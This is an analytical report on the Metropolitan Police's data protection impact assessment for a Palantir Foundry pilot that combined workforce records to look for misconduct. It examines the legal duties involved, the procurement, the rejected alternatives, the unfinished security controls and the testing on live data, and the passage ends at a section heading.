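# The Metropolitan Police's data protection impact assessment for its Palantir pilot

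## What a data protection impact assessment is and who oversees the Met

In June 2026 the technology magazine Computer Weekly published *Met Palantir pilot*, which examined a 34-page risk assessment by the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), London's main police force. The assessment covered the use of software from Palantir, an American company, on records about the Met's own officers and staff. The Met classed the work as "high-risk" and recorded several security controls as unfinished. The form asked whether the Met planned to consult the people whose data it would use, and the Met answered "Considered and not required."

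A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written assessment of the need for a project, its risks and its safeguards. UK law requires one before any high-risk use of personal data. Palantir's software, Foundry, joins data from separate systems so that analysts can work on it in one place. The pilot, which the Met formally called the Culture Standards and Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE), covered more than 50,000 current employees and some former ones. Outsiders know the Met's DPIA mainly through passages that Computer Weekly quoted, so they have to judge whether it meets the law from extracts rather than the full text.

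### When the law requires a DPIA, and what goes in it

The UK's main data protection law is the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the country kept after Brexit. Its formal title is still *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 35, if a type of processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, the "controller" must assess its impact before the processing begins. The controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including storing it and copying it to a supplier.

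Some kinds of processing always require a DPIA. One is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that feeds decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on them. Another is large-scale use of data on criminal convictions and offences, or of special category data, which has extra legal protection and includes data on health, ethnicity and religion. A third is large-scale monitoring of places open to the public. According to Computer Weekly, the Met said in its screening answers that the pilot would use special category and criminal offence data, operate on a large scale and profile individuals. Large-scale use of health data would have been enough by itself, so the UK GDPR required the Met to write a DPIA.

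Article 35 also sets the minimum contents of an assessment. The controller must systematically describe the processing and its purposes, and assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate for those purposes. It must then assess the risks to the people in the data and set out the measures it plans to take against them. Each step depends on the one before. A force that gives its purpose only as "improving culture" will struggle to show that it needs anyone's sickness record. Similarly, a force cannot say much about who might misuse the data until it has traced where the data goes.

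The word "envisages" matters for this case. A controller may list safeguards that it has not built yet, so an unfinished control in a DPIA is not in itself a breach of Article 35. (The UK GDPR has a separate duty to keep data secure, and that one applies from the moment the processing starts.)

The controller must also seek the advice of its data protection officer (DPO), the official who advises an organisation independently on data protection law, but Article 35 does not oblige it to follow that advice. In the pilot, a separate senior responsible officer answered for the project and accepted its remaining risks. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. It must review the processing against the DPIA where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. The Met could therefore properly describe its DPIA as "an evolving document",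 as it did in the accompanying email, but the law requires a first version before the data arrives.

Article 35 does not require a controller to publish its DPIA. The article's only publishing requirement is that the regulator publish a list of the kinds of processing that need one. A public body can therefore comply fully even if nobody outside it ever reads its DPIA, though the document may become public through a freedom of information request or in some other way.

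### When the regulator must see it first

The regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces both data protection and freedom of information law. On 30 September 2026, a board-led body called the Information Commission took over its functions, with the same role and powers, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator is still commonly called the ICO.

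Most DPIAs never go to the ICO. Article 36 of the UK GDPR requires the controller to consult the ICO before processing where the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures" to mitigate that risk. In its guidance, the ICO interprets this more narrowly than the literal wording, which would cover nearly every DPIA because high risk is the reason for writing one. Under the guidance, the controller must consult only if the "residual risk", the risk left after taking its safeguards into account, is still high. It may not start processing until it has done so.

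A DPIA may list planned safeguards, but the ICO's guidance refers to measures the controller has taken, and a log of who opened which record does not restrain anyone until it is switched on. One could argue that a project with high-risk data and half its controls pending still carries a high residual risk on its first day. The Met could answer that other safeguards had already reduced the risk. Computer Weekly did not report whether the force consulted the ICO. That decision was initially the force's own, because the organisation that writes the DPIA also rates the remaining risk.

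Consulting the ICO also takes time. The controller sends it the DPIA, the purposes and methods of the processing, the safeguards, its DPO's contact details and an account of who is responsible for what. The ICO then has eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend to fourteen in complex cases, and the period may be paused while it waits for more information. It may clear the project, suggest further safeguards, issue a formal warning, or limit or ban the processing. The Met had planned a pilot of eight to twelve weeks, so consulting the ICO first could have taken longer than the pilot itself. The rules therefore give any force in a hurry an incentive to find that its residual risk is not high, though there is no evidence that the Met reasoned this way.

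### Employer or investigator: the two regimes

All of this assumes that the UK GDPR governed the pilot, which is not automatic for a police force. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, explains in its *Data protection introduction* that the UK GDPR covers "general processing", while Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers processing for law enforcement. According to the ICO's *Scope and key definitions*, which one applies depends on the primary purpose of the processing. Part 3 applies when a police force processes data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime, and the UK GDPR applies when it does so to run its payroll, manage its staff or survey the public about its reputation.

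Part 3 has its own DPIA duty, in section 64 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which likewise requires an assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The required contents differ slightly. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments*, its guidance for law enforcement bodies, lists a general description of the processing, the risks, the measures to address them, and the safeguards and evidence of compliance. It does not list necessity and proportionality separately, but in its example of a force considering buying a surveillance drone, the force uses its DPIA to assess whether the drone would be proportionate. Section 65, as Parliament first enacted it, required a controller that intended to create a filing system to consult the regulator on much the same terms as Article 36. Under Part 3, the ICO gives itself six weeks to reply, plus a month for complex cases.

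The choice of regime affects the rules around the DPIA more than the DPIA itself. People's rights over their data differ between the regimes, as do the grounds on which a force may use it. Part 3 also has its own rules on keeping logs. For sensitive data such as health records, Part 3 requires either the person's consent or processing that is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, as the High Court set out in a 2019 judgment published by The National Archives. A force that relies on strict necessity must also meet one of a list of statutory conditions. Either way, it must have a written policy in place.

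Police misconduct investigations can involve both the UK GDPR and Part 3. The ICO gives the example of a professional standards department (the unit that looks into complaints about officers) using personnel records to investigate something that is not criminal, which falls under the UK GDPR. If a possible crime comes to light, the relevant data goes to a specialist team whose work falls under Part 3, while the personnel department may continue its side of the case under the UK GDPR. Forces prepare for both. Police Scotland's *Privacy notice professional standards department*, for example, cites the UK GDPR and Part 3 together.

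The Met's pilot repeated this situation 50,000 times. When the records were loaded, nobody knew which would point to an unhappy team, a disciplinary matter or an offence. The Met told Computer Weekly that it wanted to find "potential standards, welfare or cultural concerns", which sounds like an employer's aim. The quoted passages of the DPIA also use the UK GDPR's terms, "special category data" and "lawful basis", whereas Part 3 uses "sensitive processing". But the DPIA also listed reducing corruption as an aim, and corruption is often a crime. The UK GDPR looks like the better fit for most of the work, with Part 3 applying to any case that became criminal, but the published extracts do not settle the question.

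The *Data Use and Access Act 2025* changed both regimes during this period. The government's commencement page for the Act shows that ministers made regulations in September 2025 to bring in some amendments to Part 3, and that most of the Act's other data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026. The February date falls between the first completion of the Met's DPIA, on 3 November 2025, and the DPO's written advice, on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)* now describes all the Act's data protection provisions as in force. According to an ICO summary, they include a definition of consent for Part 3 and a new ground for processing, "recognised legitimate interests", which does not require an organisation to weigh its own interests against the individual's, as it usually must. The dates matter little for the DPIA duty itself, because the official text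 of Article 35, current to July 2026, shows no amendment by the 2025 Act.

### Controller and processor

Both regimes distinguish the controller from the "processor", which section 32 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* defines as anyone, other than the controller's own employees, who processes personal data on the controller's behalf. In the pilot, the Met chose which records to load and what to look for, so it was the controller. Palantir was a processor as long as it only ran the software for the Met's purposes. A processor can be liable for breaches, but the controller must write the DPIA.

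A company's role under data protection law depends on how it uses the data. The Met's data protection officer noted in the DPIA that if Palantir meant to train its own models on the force's data, it would presumably be acting as an "independent controller" for that purpose. Palantir would then be deciding for itself why to use Met officers' records, and would need its own lawful basis for doing so.

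### What a court can do about a bad DPIA

The leading case is about South Wales Police's trial of AFR Locate, a facial recognition system that compares faces picked up by CCTV cameras with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged two uses of the system, in December 2017 and March 2018, as well as its continuing use. He argued, among other things, that the force's DPIA did not comply with section 64.

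The High Court rejected the claim in 2019. It thought a court should not second-guess a conscientious assessment unless the controller had approached the task on a "demonstrably false" footing or in a way that was "clearly lacking". It found that South Wales Police had made a conscientious assessment and let the DPIA stand.

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) the Court of Appeal disagreed about the result, though not for most of the reasons argued before it. Lawyers for Bridges said the DPIA ignored people who were not on any watchlist. Counsel for the Information Commissioner, who had joined the case, called its treatment of privacy "negligible at best". The judges thought some of this criticism unfair, because the DPIA had acknowledged that the technology might seem intrusive, discussed Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (the right to respect for private life),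 and said openly that the force meant to process as many faces as possible.

The DPIA failed because it wrongly concluded that South Wales Police's use of the system would satisfy Article 8. Earlier in the same judgment, the court had held that this use did not satisfy Article 8, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The judges said the "inevitable consequence" was that the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or addressed measures to deal with them. In its order (2020), the Court of Appeal formally declared that the DPIA did not comply with section 64(3)(b) and (c).

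A court can declare a police DPIA unlawful if it rests on a legal mistake, even if the force wrote it in good faith. In *Bridges*, the DPIA was unlawful because of a breach the court had already found, and the judges did not set a general standard of thoroughness. Someone challenging the Met's DPIA would have to show that the pilot itself broke the law in a way the force had missed, or meet the High Court's "clearly lacking" test, which the Court of Appeal did not overrule. *Bridges* was decided under section 64, not the UK GDPR, but a court would probably reason the same way under the UK GDPR because Article 35 also requires an assessment of risks and of the measures against them.

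Another passage is relevant to any pilot. The High Court had been reassured because South Wales Police was still running a trial and might improve its policies. The Court of Appeal found this "a little curious". An interference with private life must have a proper basis in law, even when the police are testing a new technology.

### Who oversees the Met

The body closest to the force is the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), the part of City Hall that oversees the Met and must approve its larger contracts. That approval can be an obstacle. Wood (2026), in *Met chief says London will be 'less safe' after Khan blocks Palantir*, reported on the row after the mayor, Sadiq Khan, stopped a much bigger Palantir deal. The Met also has to explain its decisions to MOPAC. In a letter to the deputy mayor for policing, the Met's deputy commissioner, Jukes (2026), defends the force's dealings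 with Palantir and recalls an open letter in which the commissioner promised the mayor and the home secretary to make better use of data on problem behaviour. But MOPAC's power over contracts depends on their size, not the sensitivity of the data, so a cheap project may not need its approval even if it is very risky.

The London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, questions people in public. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) reported that the Assembly had heard from the human rights group Liberty about public distrust of the Met's AI, and from Louis Mosley of Palantir's UK business. The Assembly can embarrass a force or a supplier, but it does not approve the Met's contracts.

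The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, is less directly involved. In June 2026 it was asked in a parliamentary question whether the Met's DPO had reviewed and re-approved the DPIA as the pilot grew. The minister Sarah Jones replied that forces are operationally independent, and that the department does not review their DPIAs and did not hold the information (Home Office, *Metropolitan Police*, 2026).

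The ICO is the one outside body whose job is data protection. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the ICO had given the force a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, an outside crime-reporting platform. According to the ICO's *One year on* (2026), the 2025 Act also lets it compel witnesses to attend interviews and call for reports from approved persons, powers it means to keep for the most serious cases. But the ICO does not routinely sign off DPIAs. The people who check a police DPIA before the data moves all work for the police, unless the force reports a high residual risk or the ICO has its own reason to ask.

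## Why the Met chose Palantir and what the pilot was meant to do: autumn 2025

At the start of October 2025 the BBC broadcast *Undercover in the Police*, an episode of its investigative series Panorama. A reporter had secretly filmed officers at Charing Cross police station in central London. Some called for immigrants to be shot, revelled in using force and dismissed rape claims. According to the London Assembly's *The Met's response to Charing Cross Panorama* (2025), officers also hid their real opinions because they were wary of new colleagues and the Met's professional standards department. The Met later dismissed ten serving or former officers, according to its *Annual Governance Statement 2025/26*.

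The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, wrote an open letter to the home secretary and the mayor, dated to 2 October by the London Assembly's *Officer misconduct at the Met* (2026). The letter, reproduced in the BBC's *In full*, is mostly about suspensions, vetting and leadership. In a few lines on data, Rowley wrote that the Met was "testing new ways to use AI and data insights" to understand its workforce, together with an unnamed "leading expert in data integration and analytics". He had also promised to use AI to spot "troubling trends in our staff's behaviour" in the Metropolitan Police's *Statement in relation to this evening's BBC Panorama*, issued on the night of the broadcast.

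Rowley wrote "we are testing" about twelve days before Palantir's contract started on 14 October, according to the DPIA. If Palantir was the leading expert, the Met had informally picked its supplier before signing anything, and a month before completing the DPIA. But Rowley may have meant another firm, or a demonstration without real records.

In the DPIA, the Met said the pilot's purpose was "to respond to the gravity of recent events", and named the Panorama film. That explains why the Met acted when it did, but not which records it needed. It's also doubtful that better use of records would have exposed the misconduct at Charing Cross. Rowley told the Home Affairs Committee in February 2026 that the Met had held no "particular strand of information about that misconduct" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The Panorama footage was of colleagues talking in a custody suite, and officers who hide their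 views from professional standards are unlikely to leave much trace of them in a duty roster.

Operation Onyx gave the Met a better argument for the pilot than Charing Cross did. Rowley described how the force had re-examined a decade of sexual allegations against people who still worked there. Of the 1,600 cases it reviewed, nearly 400 ended with the person leaving. No single allegation had been enough to remove them, and Rowley argued that the force could judge someone differently once it looked at everything it knew about them. But Onyx reviewed allegations, while the pilot would add records such as sick leave and overtime, which don't allege any wrongdoing.

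Jukes (2026) says in his letter to the deputy mayor, *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, that the Met had "tried and failed on several occasions" to join up its workforce records. He gives no dates or reasons for the failures, so it's hard to tell whether the Met had lacked the right software or its records were in poor shape, a problem that new software would do much less to solve.

### What the Met planned to build

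In the DPIA, the Met described the pilot as a "public health approach to reducing complaints, corruption and misconduct", with primary, secondary and tertiary prevention. In medicine, these terms mean stopping a disease before it starts, catching it early, and limiting the harm once someone has it. In a police force, primary prevention might mean fixing a badly run team before anyone misbehaves. Secondary prevention could be a conversation with an officer whose record has started to look unusual, and tertiary prevention could be an investigation.

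These aims require different data. A force can use monthly totals without names to find a station with unhappy staff, but to investigate an officer it needs records that identify them. The extracts that Computer Weekly published don't show which records the Met meant to use for each tier.

The pilot centred on an "enterprise data observatory" with about 90 metrics drawn from 90 data sources. One source was Centurion, software that police forces use to record public complaints, conduct allegations, grievances and civil claims. Others covered sickness absence, disabled employees, stop and search, and custody. The Met also confirmed in its screening answers that the pilot would use data about children under 13, so some of the records must have concerned relatives or members of the public rather than staff.

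The observatory was intended for "local leaders" as well as investigators. In its governance statement, the Metropolitan Police says these leaders can use it to analyse cultural trends, cases and issues in their own command units. The contract notice, copied in Stotles' *Unified Data Platform Phase 1*, also covers more than misconduct. It lists three objectives: to bring internal data together for professional standards work, to integrate back-office data for "enterprise reporting", and to test whether the software could find patterns, automate some analysis and "support officer-led decisions". Enterprise reporting is ordinary management information, which a force would want regardless of any misconduct.

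The Met included sickness and overtime because, a spokesperson said in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*, there was evidence "to suggest a correlation" between high sickness, absence or overtime and failings in standards, culture and behaviour. The correlation may be real, and it would be a decent reason to look at a team where all three were rising, but it's a weaker reason to look at a named officer because illness is far more common than corruption.

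### How Foundry joins records

Foundry is a general-purpose product. Hospitals, manufacturers and armies also use it, and each customer decides what to put in it. Usually, connectors first copy records from each source system into Foundry, either once or on a schedule. The source systems keep running as before. Engineers then write "pipelines", chains of small programs that clean the copies and put them into a common format.

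The next step is to match records to people. This is easy if every system uses the same staff number, but harder if a member of the public makes a complaint and remembers only the officer's surname. A wrong match puts a complaint about one officer on another officer's record. Palantir calls the resulting layer an "ontology". A user sees each person linked to their shifts, complaints and devices, instead of rows in separate tables. The software can then calculate metrics for each person or team, show them on dashboards, and send an alert when a metric crosses a threshold. Customers can also connect language models to summarise documents or answer questions about the data.

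In an April 2026 press release, the Metropolitan Police gave the example of "minimal workplace attendance alongside declared secondary employment", meaning an officer who is rarely at work and has told the force about a second job. The release doesn't describe the calculation, but it might work like this. Suppose an officer is rostered for 20 shifts in a month, and door records place her in a Met building on 7 of them. Her attendance is 35%, while the Met expects 80 to 100% from operational officers. Foundry would link that figure to her entry in the register of second jobs and raise an alert based on the combination.

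Now suppose she was on sick leave for 6 of the missing shifts. Without those, her attendance is 7 out of 14, or 50%. If she also spent 5 shifts giving evidence in court, it is 7 out of 9, or 78%, which is just below the expected range. The Met would need her sickness and court records to clear her. This is a good reason to load many sources, because an alert based on two of them can be badly wrong. But almost any record might explain an absence, so the same reasoning could justify loading almost any record.

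Another weakness is that the officer in the example had declared her second job. The rule would miss an officer who kept a job secret, even though he has more to hide, because he would have no entry in the register. The Met could look for him in other ways, such as through activity on his work phone, but that would mean using more intrusive data. The Met did, however, present the pattern only as a reason for professional standards staff to check whether the officer in the example was following policy and whether she needed "further action or support".

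The Met has disclosed much less about its own configuration. It connected its in-house data platform, the EDP, to Foundry first, by 3 November 2025. Jukes describes an "always on 'discovery' tool" for identifying wrongdoing, which suggests standing alerts as well as one-off searches. The published extracts and the Met's statements don't give the list of metrics or the thresholds, or show whether alerts come from simple rules like the one above or from a statistical model.

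It's also unclear how much of the decision-making Foundry automated. The Met listed automated decision-making in its screening answers, but in April it said that automation supported analysis "rather than replacing professional judgement". Both could be accurate if the software selected which officers to examine and a person decided what to do next. Being selected already affects an officer, especially if hundreds of colleagues are not.

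### The contract and the £500,000 line

The Met bought the pilot through G-Cloud 14, a catalogue of cloud services run by the government's central purchasing agency. Suppliers compete for a place in the catalogue, and a public body can then sign a "call-off" contract with one of them without holding a new tender. Jukes calls the purchase compliant, and nothing in the published record contradicts him. But compliance doesn't show that anyone compared Palantir with a rival for this job.

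The notice puts the value at £489,999. According to Jukes, the Met must seek MOPAC's approval for all spending over £500,000, a limit that he says is "holding back our reform". An earlier Mayor of London decision, *PCD 1577 Enterprise Data Platform*, describes the rule slightly differently, saying that the deputy mayor may "call in" any proposed contract of £500,000 or more. The pilot was £10,001 below that figure, so neither version of the rule applied to it.

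Sources give different dates for the contract. Computer Weekly's timeline, taken from the DPIA, says it started on 14 October 2025 and was due to end on 13 January 2026. In *New fears over spread of Palantir's influence after 'Big Brother' Met police*, an investigation for The Nerve, Colbert and Osborne-Crowley (2026) report that the contract in the official notice ran from 1 February to 30 April 2026. UK Spending's *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* (2026) dates the notice to 23 February, and The Justice Gap reports that the Met signed the deal that month.

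Jukes's letter helps to reconcile the dates in the DPIA and the notice. He describes a three-month pilot that the Met then extended for another three months. October to January is three months, and so is February to April. Most likely, the DPIA gives the original term and the notice gives the extension. This doesn't fit perfectly, because the DPIA's log records that the Met extended the pilot on 8 January, before the first term ended, and at that point only to 31 March.

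The £489,999 pilot contract almost certainly paid for three months rather than six. The Met later bought a further 12 months of the same capability for £1,959,996, according to Stotles' *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability*. That is £163,333 a month, and three months at that rate comes to exactly £489,999.

It also explains the suspicious-looking 999. A quarterly charge of £490,000, split into monthly payments in whole pounds, produces that figure even if nobody was trying to stay under a limit. It doesn't explain why the quarterly charge was £490,000, and there is no direct evidence about that either way.

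It is unclear which three months the Met paid for. The notice points to February to April, but it is titled "Phase 1", and Colbert and Osborne-Crowley treat it as the original contract. The DPIA's log also records an extension to the end of April only on 4 March, after the notice had come out. Perhaps the Met paid for the first term, got the extension free, and published the notice late with the newer dates. Either way, half of the pilot has no published price. At the same rate, that half would have cost another £489,999, bringing the total to £979,998, nearly twice the threshold for MOPAC's involvement.

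Jukes says the extension was "within the scheme of delegation", the rules on what the Met may approve for itself. That can be right only if Palantir supplied the other three months free or very cheaply, or if the rules let the Met count the two terms separately. A free period would fit the company's history. Colbert and Osborne-Crowley recall that in 2023 the government's chief commercial officer complained to Palantir about offering services at "zero or nominal cost to gain a commercial foothold", after the company had built a system for the Homes for Ukraine refugee scheme without charging for six months. It is not known whether Palantir did the same for the Met. When Colbert and Osborne-Crowley asked about the cost of a further short extension, to 15 May, the Met's press office said this was "commercially sensitive".

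### Were the alternatives "not viable"?

In the DPIA, the Met wrote that it had "considered" alternatives to Foundry and found them "not viable". Computer Weekly found that the document named no other supplier and included no criteria or comparison. When it asked the Met for the list of suppliers, the criteria and the business case, the force declined to provide them.

The only alternative the Met discussed was the EDP. City Hall's decision paper set out a plan to spend £16.4m on the platform over five years from 2023/24, because the Met had built so many separate data systems that it was duplicating work and struggling to meet its legal duties. Data was meant to flow through the EDP alone. The platform would grow one use at a time, and the Met would update an overarching DPIA at each step. The Palantir pilot instead put about 90 data sources under a single new DPIA.

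The Met makes a convincing case that the EDP was not ready for this job by autumn 2025. The Met was still connecting systems to it, and wrote in the DPIA that Foundry's AI capability was "not available with the EDP". Jukes says the platform was progressing more slowly than the Met wanted and could deliver only part of what it needed. The Met connected more core systems and added automation tools during 2025/26, but Jukes still expected the in-house infrastructure to take several years to mature.

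However, the Met wrote in the DPIA that Palantir offered "more enhanced capability" than the EDP could currently provide, "and this pilot is validating that". If the pilot was still testing whether Foundry was better, the Met had not yet confirmed this when it gave it as a reason for the purchase. It is reasonable to run a pilot to test a hypothesis, but a hypothesis is a poor basis for calling the other options unviable.

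Ruling out the EDP also doesn't rule out other companies. On 7 August 2025, two months before Panorama, the Met held a webinar for technology suppliers about a planned "dynamic market", a list of approved firms it could invite to bid. Stotles' *Precise Policing Phase 2* lists "graph based data analytics" alongside the EDP in the planned scope. Such software maps the links between people, places and events, which is close to what the pilot needed. The market opened on 3 December with 29 suppliers, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025). They included Palantir, but also Quantexa, a British company that specialises in linking records about the same person, and Peregrine, an American company that sells data integration to police forces.

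Being on that list doesn't prove that a firm could have done the work, and the market opened seven weeks too late for the October contract. But it was open well before 1 February, when the contract in the published notice began, so the Met could have used the extension to ask another firm for a price.

Jukes describes a search of suppliers that found "only one viable service offering", but that was in spring 2026 and for a much larger Palantir contract, which MOPAC refused. It doesn't show what the Met did in October. For the pilot, he says instead that Palantir came "strongly recommended" by Bedfordshire Police, City of London Police and NHS England. A buyer in a hurry would reasonably give these recommendations weight, but each organisation could vouch only for the product it had bought. NHS England uses Palantir to run a health data platform, which is a very different task from looking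 for misconduct among its own staff.

Speed was probably the real reason. The Met wrote in the DPIA that Palantir was "faster" and could produce a minimum viable product, the simplest version that people can use, in the time the Met needed. The contract began five weeks after the BBC first put its allegations to the force, and less than two weeks after Rowley's public promise. Hardly any competitive process fits into that time, so "not viable" may have meant little more than not available that month. The Met had set the deadline itself, and according to the DPIA's log, users still had no minimum viable product to test in mid-March.

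The Met also recorded the main long-term drawback of this choice in the DPIA, a "risk of lock-in with multiple data sources routing outside of EDP". The Met could export its records from Foundry and still have to rebuild the connections, matching rules, metrics and dashboards elsewhere, and its staff would have to learn a new system. Each source that went into Foundry instead of the EDP added to that work and took effort away from the EDP, which was supposed to make Foundry unnecessary. By June 2026 Jukes was asking MOPAC to approve another 12 months of the pilot's functions so that the Met could keep the benefits it had gained. The Met still had no working replacement, though a force might ask for an extension after any successful pilot.

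## Data loaded before the safeguards were finished: November 2025 to March 2026

The Met completed its DPIA on 3 November 2025 and began loading staff records into Foundry on 18 December. That gave it about six weeks to finish the safeguards it had marked as incomplete, and it is not clear that it did. The Met doesn't seem to have published this DPIA, although its website has others, including the *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* on facial recognition. Computer Weekly remains the main source for the pilot's DPIA.

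### What the Met classed as high-risk

The Met said in its screening answers that the pilot would involve tracking, monitoring and surveillance in public areas, as well as profiling, AI and automated decisions. The Met also expected to use data about children under 13 and other vulnerable people. Taken at face value, these answers relate to all three kinds of processing that always require a DPIA.

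The Met answered yes to surveillance in public areas, which is surprising for a project about its own workforce. Officers spend much of their working time in public, so perhaps the Met meant that any record of where they had been on duty would cover public places too. Some officers told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that they thought the force could track them through their work phones and laptops. The published extracts don't show whether the pilot used location data from devices, and the Met may have answered yes just to be cautious.

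In answer to question 2.25, the Met wrote that it would analyse health data for "trends related to adverse sickness leave patterns". The extracts don't include a definition of "adverse", which is hard to define from a list of dates. On a chart of absences, an officer who takes several days off every three weeks for chemotherapy may look much like a colleague who calls in sick to get long weekends.

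To tell the two apart, the Met needs to know why each was away, and the reasons are far more sensitive than the dates. If it loads the reasons into Foundry, it creates a second store of medical information about its staff. If it loads only the dates, some alerts will be about people who are ill. It could also leave the reasons in the personnel system and let someone look them up only after an alert. That would expose fewer people's diagnoses but would still put the officer with cancer on a list. It isn't known which option the Met chose.

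Joining the records also created a security risk. The Met wrote in the DPIA that the work in Foundry was "heavily focused on the personal data, and actions" of its employees, and that it "could cause harm" if someone copied the data out of the system without permission. Before the pilot, a thief might have had to break into several systems to get an officer's complaints, grievances and sick leave records, but in Foundry a single account might be enough. A criminal under investigation could use that information to put pressure on the investigating officer.

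The Metropolitan Police has stressed that the pilot brings together data the force "already lawfully holds". That is relevant to whether it could have the records, but it doesn't address the danger of making a second copy that puts everything about a person in one place.

### The unfinished controls

Computer Weekly reported that five controls were incomplete.

| Control | Status in the DPIA | What it protects against |
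|---|---|---|
| Automated access controls | "Partially implemented" | Users opening records that they don't need for their job |
| Access logging | "Planned but not yet in place" | Misuse that nobody can trace afterwards |
| Performance tests | Not planned | A system that slows down or fails under a full load of data |
| Review, retention and disposal of data | "Not been conducted" | The Met or its supplier keeping records for too long |
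| Documentation of how data flows and changes | None | Errors and leftover copies that nobody can find |

The entry on retention is garbled, since a capability cannot be "conducted", but it probably means that the Met had not checked whether Foundry could manage the review and deletion of records.

A manager with a Foundry account might want to read the sickness record of a colleague who is applying for the same promotion. Complete access controls would stop him, because he doesn't manage her and has no work reason to see it. Partial controls might let him read it, and it isn't known which controls were working.

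An access log would show who opened a record, which record it was and when. Without one, an officer could read that a colleague has been off with depression and tell the rest of the station, and nobody could prove where he learned it. If she complained, investigators could list everyone who was able to open her record, but not identify who did. The innocent people on that list couldn't clear themselves either. This is an awkward gap in a tool for finding misconduct, since "misuse of MPS systems" was among the offences that the Metropolitan Police said it had identified with the pilot's help in April.

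The risk may have been smaller than this example suggests, at least at first. Foundry may have kept its own technical logs, in which case the entry could refer to the Met's arrangements for collecting and checking them. Few managers are likely to have had accounts before April, also, because there was no finished product for them to use. The people with access over the winter were probably the engineers and analysts building it. They would have been a smaller group and easier to vet, but people who build data pipelines often need to see the raw records, so each may have been able to see more than a manager would. The number of people with access isn't public.

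The gaps in retention and documentation also made each other worse. If the Met deletes an old, unfounded complaint from Centurion, its complaints system, Foundry may still hold the original copy, a cleaned-up version that a pipeline produced, and a dashboard that counts the complaint in the officer's total. Someone who doesn't know about all three might delete the original copy and leave the total unchanged. The officer would then have a complaint counted against him that the Met could no longer explain and that he would find very hard to dispute.

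Performance tests matter less for privacy. They usually measure speed and how much data a system can handle, so even if the Met had planned them, they would not have shown whether the alerts about officers were correct.

None of this automatically breached the UK GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the risk and leaves the controller some choice about how to provide it. The Met could point to other protections, such as encryption or a small number of vetted users, if it had them. But having no record of who had opened the health data of 50,000 people would be hard to defend. The Met's position would be weaker if Part 3 of the Data Protection Act applied, because Part 3 specifically requires logs of who consults personal data in an automated system.

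Computer Weekly says only that the controls were incomplete "at the time of documentation", which could mean any time from November, when the Met first completed the DPIA, to 31 March, when it added the last dated entry. If the Met recorded these statuses in November, it could have finished the controls before any staff records arrived. If the statuses were still accurate at the end of March, the records had been in Foundry for more than fourteen weeks with the controls unfinished.

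The later date seems more likely for at least some of them. Whoever added the March entries had good reason to update a status that made the project look bad. On 31 March the DPO was also still recommending that the Met set up auditing so that it could fully trace what happened in the system, which would be strange if full access logging had been running since December. But people forget to update forms, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

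### Testing on live records

Organisations normally test new software on a pre-production system, a separate copy that works like the real one but that staff don't rely on. Testers can fill it with invented or disguised records. If an access control fails, a tester might see a made-up person's sick leave, for example, and someone can fix the fault before real records go in.

The Met didn't do this. In a comment dated 3 November, the senior responsible officer accepted that "full testing has not been completed in the usual manner". The officer understood that testing "in situ", meaning on the system the Met was going to use, had "partially mitigated" the risk. The officer described this as a balance between maintaining the pilot's pace and having appropriate safeguards, and ended the comment with "I am satisfied with the testing to date."

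The published extracts don't describe the tests, and it's unclear what there was to test by then. According to Computer Weekly's timeline, the Met had connected only its first system, the in-house EDP, and was still six weeks away from loading staff data in earnest. The engineers could have checked the connection, the log-ins and perhaps a sample of records. If those records were real, the Met may have started processing personal data before it had finished the DPIA, which Article 35 doesn't allow. Tests on invented records would have carried little risk but could not have shown much about how well Foundry would work with the Met's actual records.

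The Met had a serious reason to hurry. Police Professional's *Watched, not led*, a comment piece critical of the force's growing reliance on surveillance technology, accepts that someone should have identified officers like Wayne Couzens and David Carrick much earlier. Couzens, who murdered Sarah Everard in 2021, and Carrick, a serial rapist, were both serving Met officers. The piece also cites the 2023 Casey Review of the Met's standards and culture on the warning signs that the force missed. If another such officer was working for the Met in November 2025, a two-month delay could have given him more time to hurt people.

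There is also a technical argument for using real data, because invented records tend to be too clean. They may not include an officer who changed her surname or a complaint entered under the wrong staff number, and a system that joins records is most likely to go wrong in cases like these. The senior responsible officer was also approving a short trial. The contract was due to end and the data to be deleted on 13 January, so any weakness would have lasted only a few weeks.

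However, a test on live records can reveal a fault by causing the harm that the control was meant to prevent. If the Met discovered a flaw in its access controls because a sergeant had read a colleague's medical history, it could fix the flaw but couldn't undo the disclosure. The DPIA's entries on health data and exfiltration suggest that the Met understood how serious this could be.

The pilot was also limited only in time. It covered the whole workforce and about 90 data sources from the start, though the Met could have begun with one command unit and a few sources. One argument for covering everyone is that serious misconduct is rare, so a small trial would find little of it. In April the Met said it was assessing 98 officers over abuse of the duty-rostering system, about one in 500 of the people covered. At that rate, a trial on 1,000 people would have found about two. This is a good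 reason to search widely once the system is secure, but the Met didn't need everyone's records to test its access controls.

On balance, the officer's decision to accept the risk was defensible as a stopgap for a few weeks in late 2025, if the engineers tested the basics and few people had access. It became harder to defend each time the Met extended the pilot, because the officer had accepted the risk for a trial that was about to end. Computer Weekly quotes no later comment from the officer reconsidering the decision.

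### A pilot without a product

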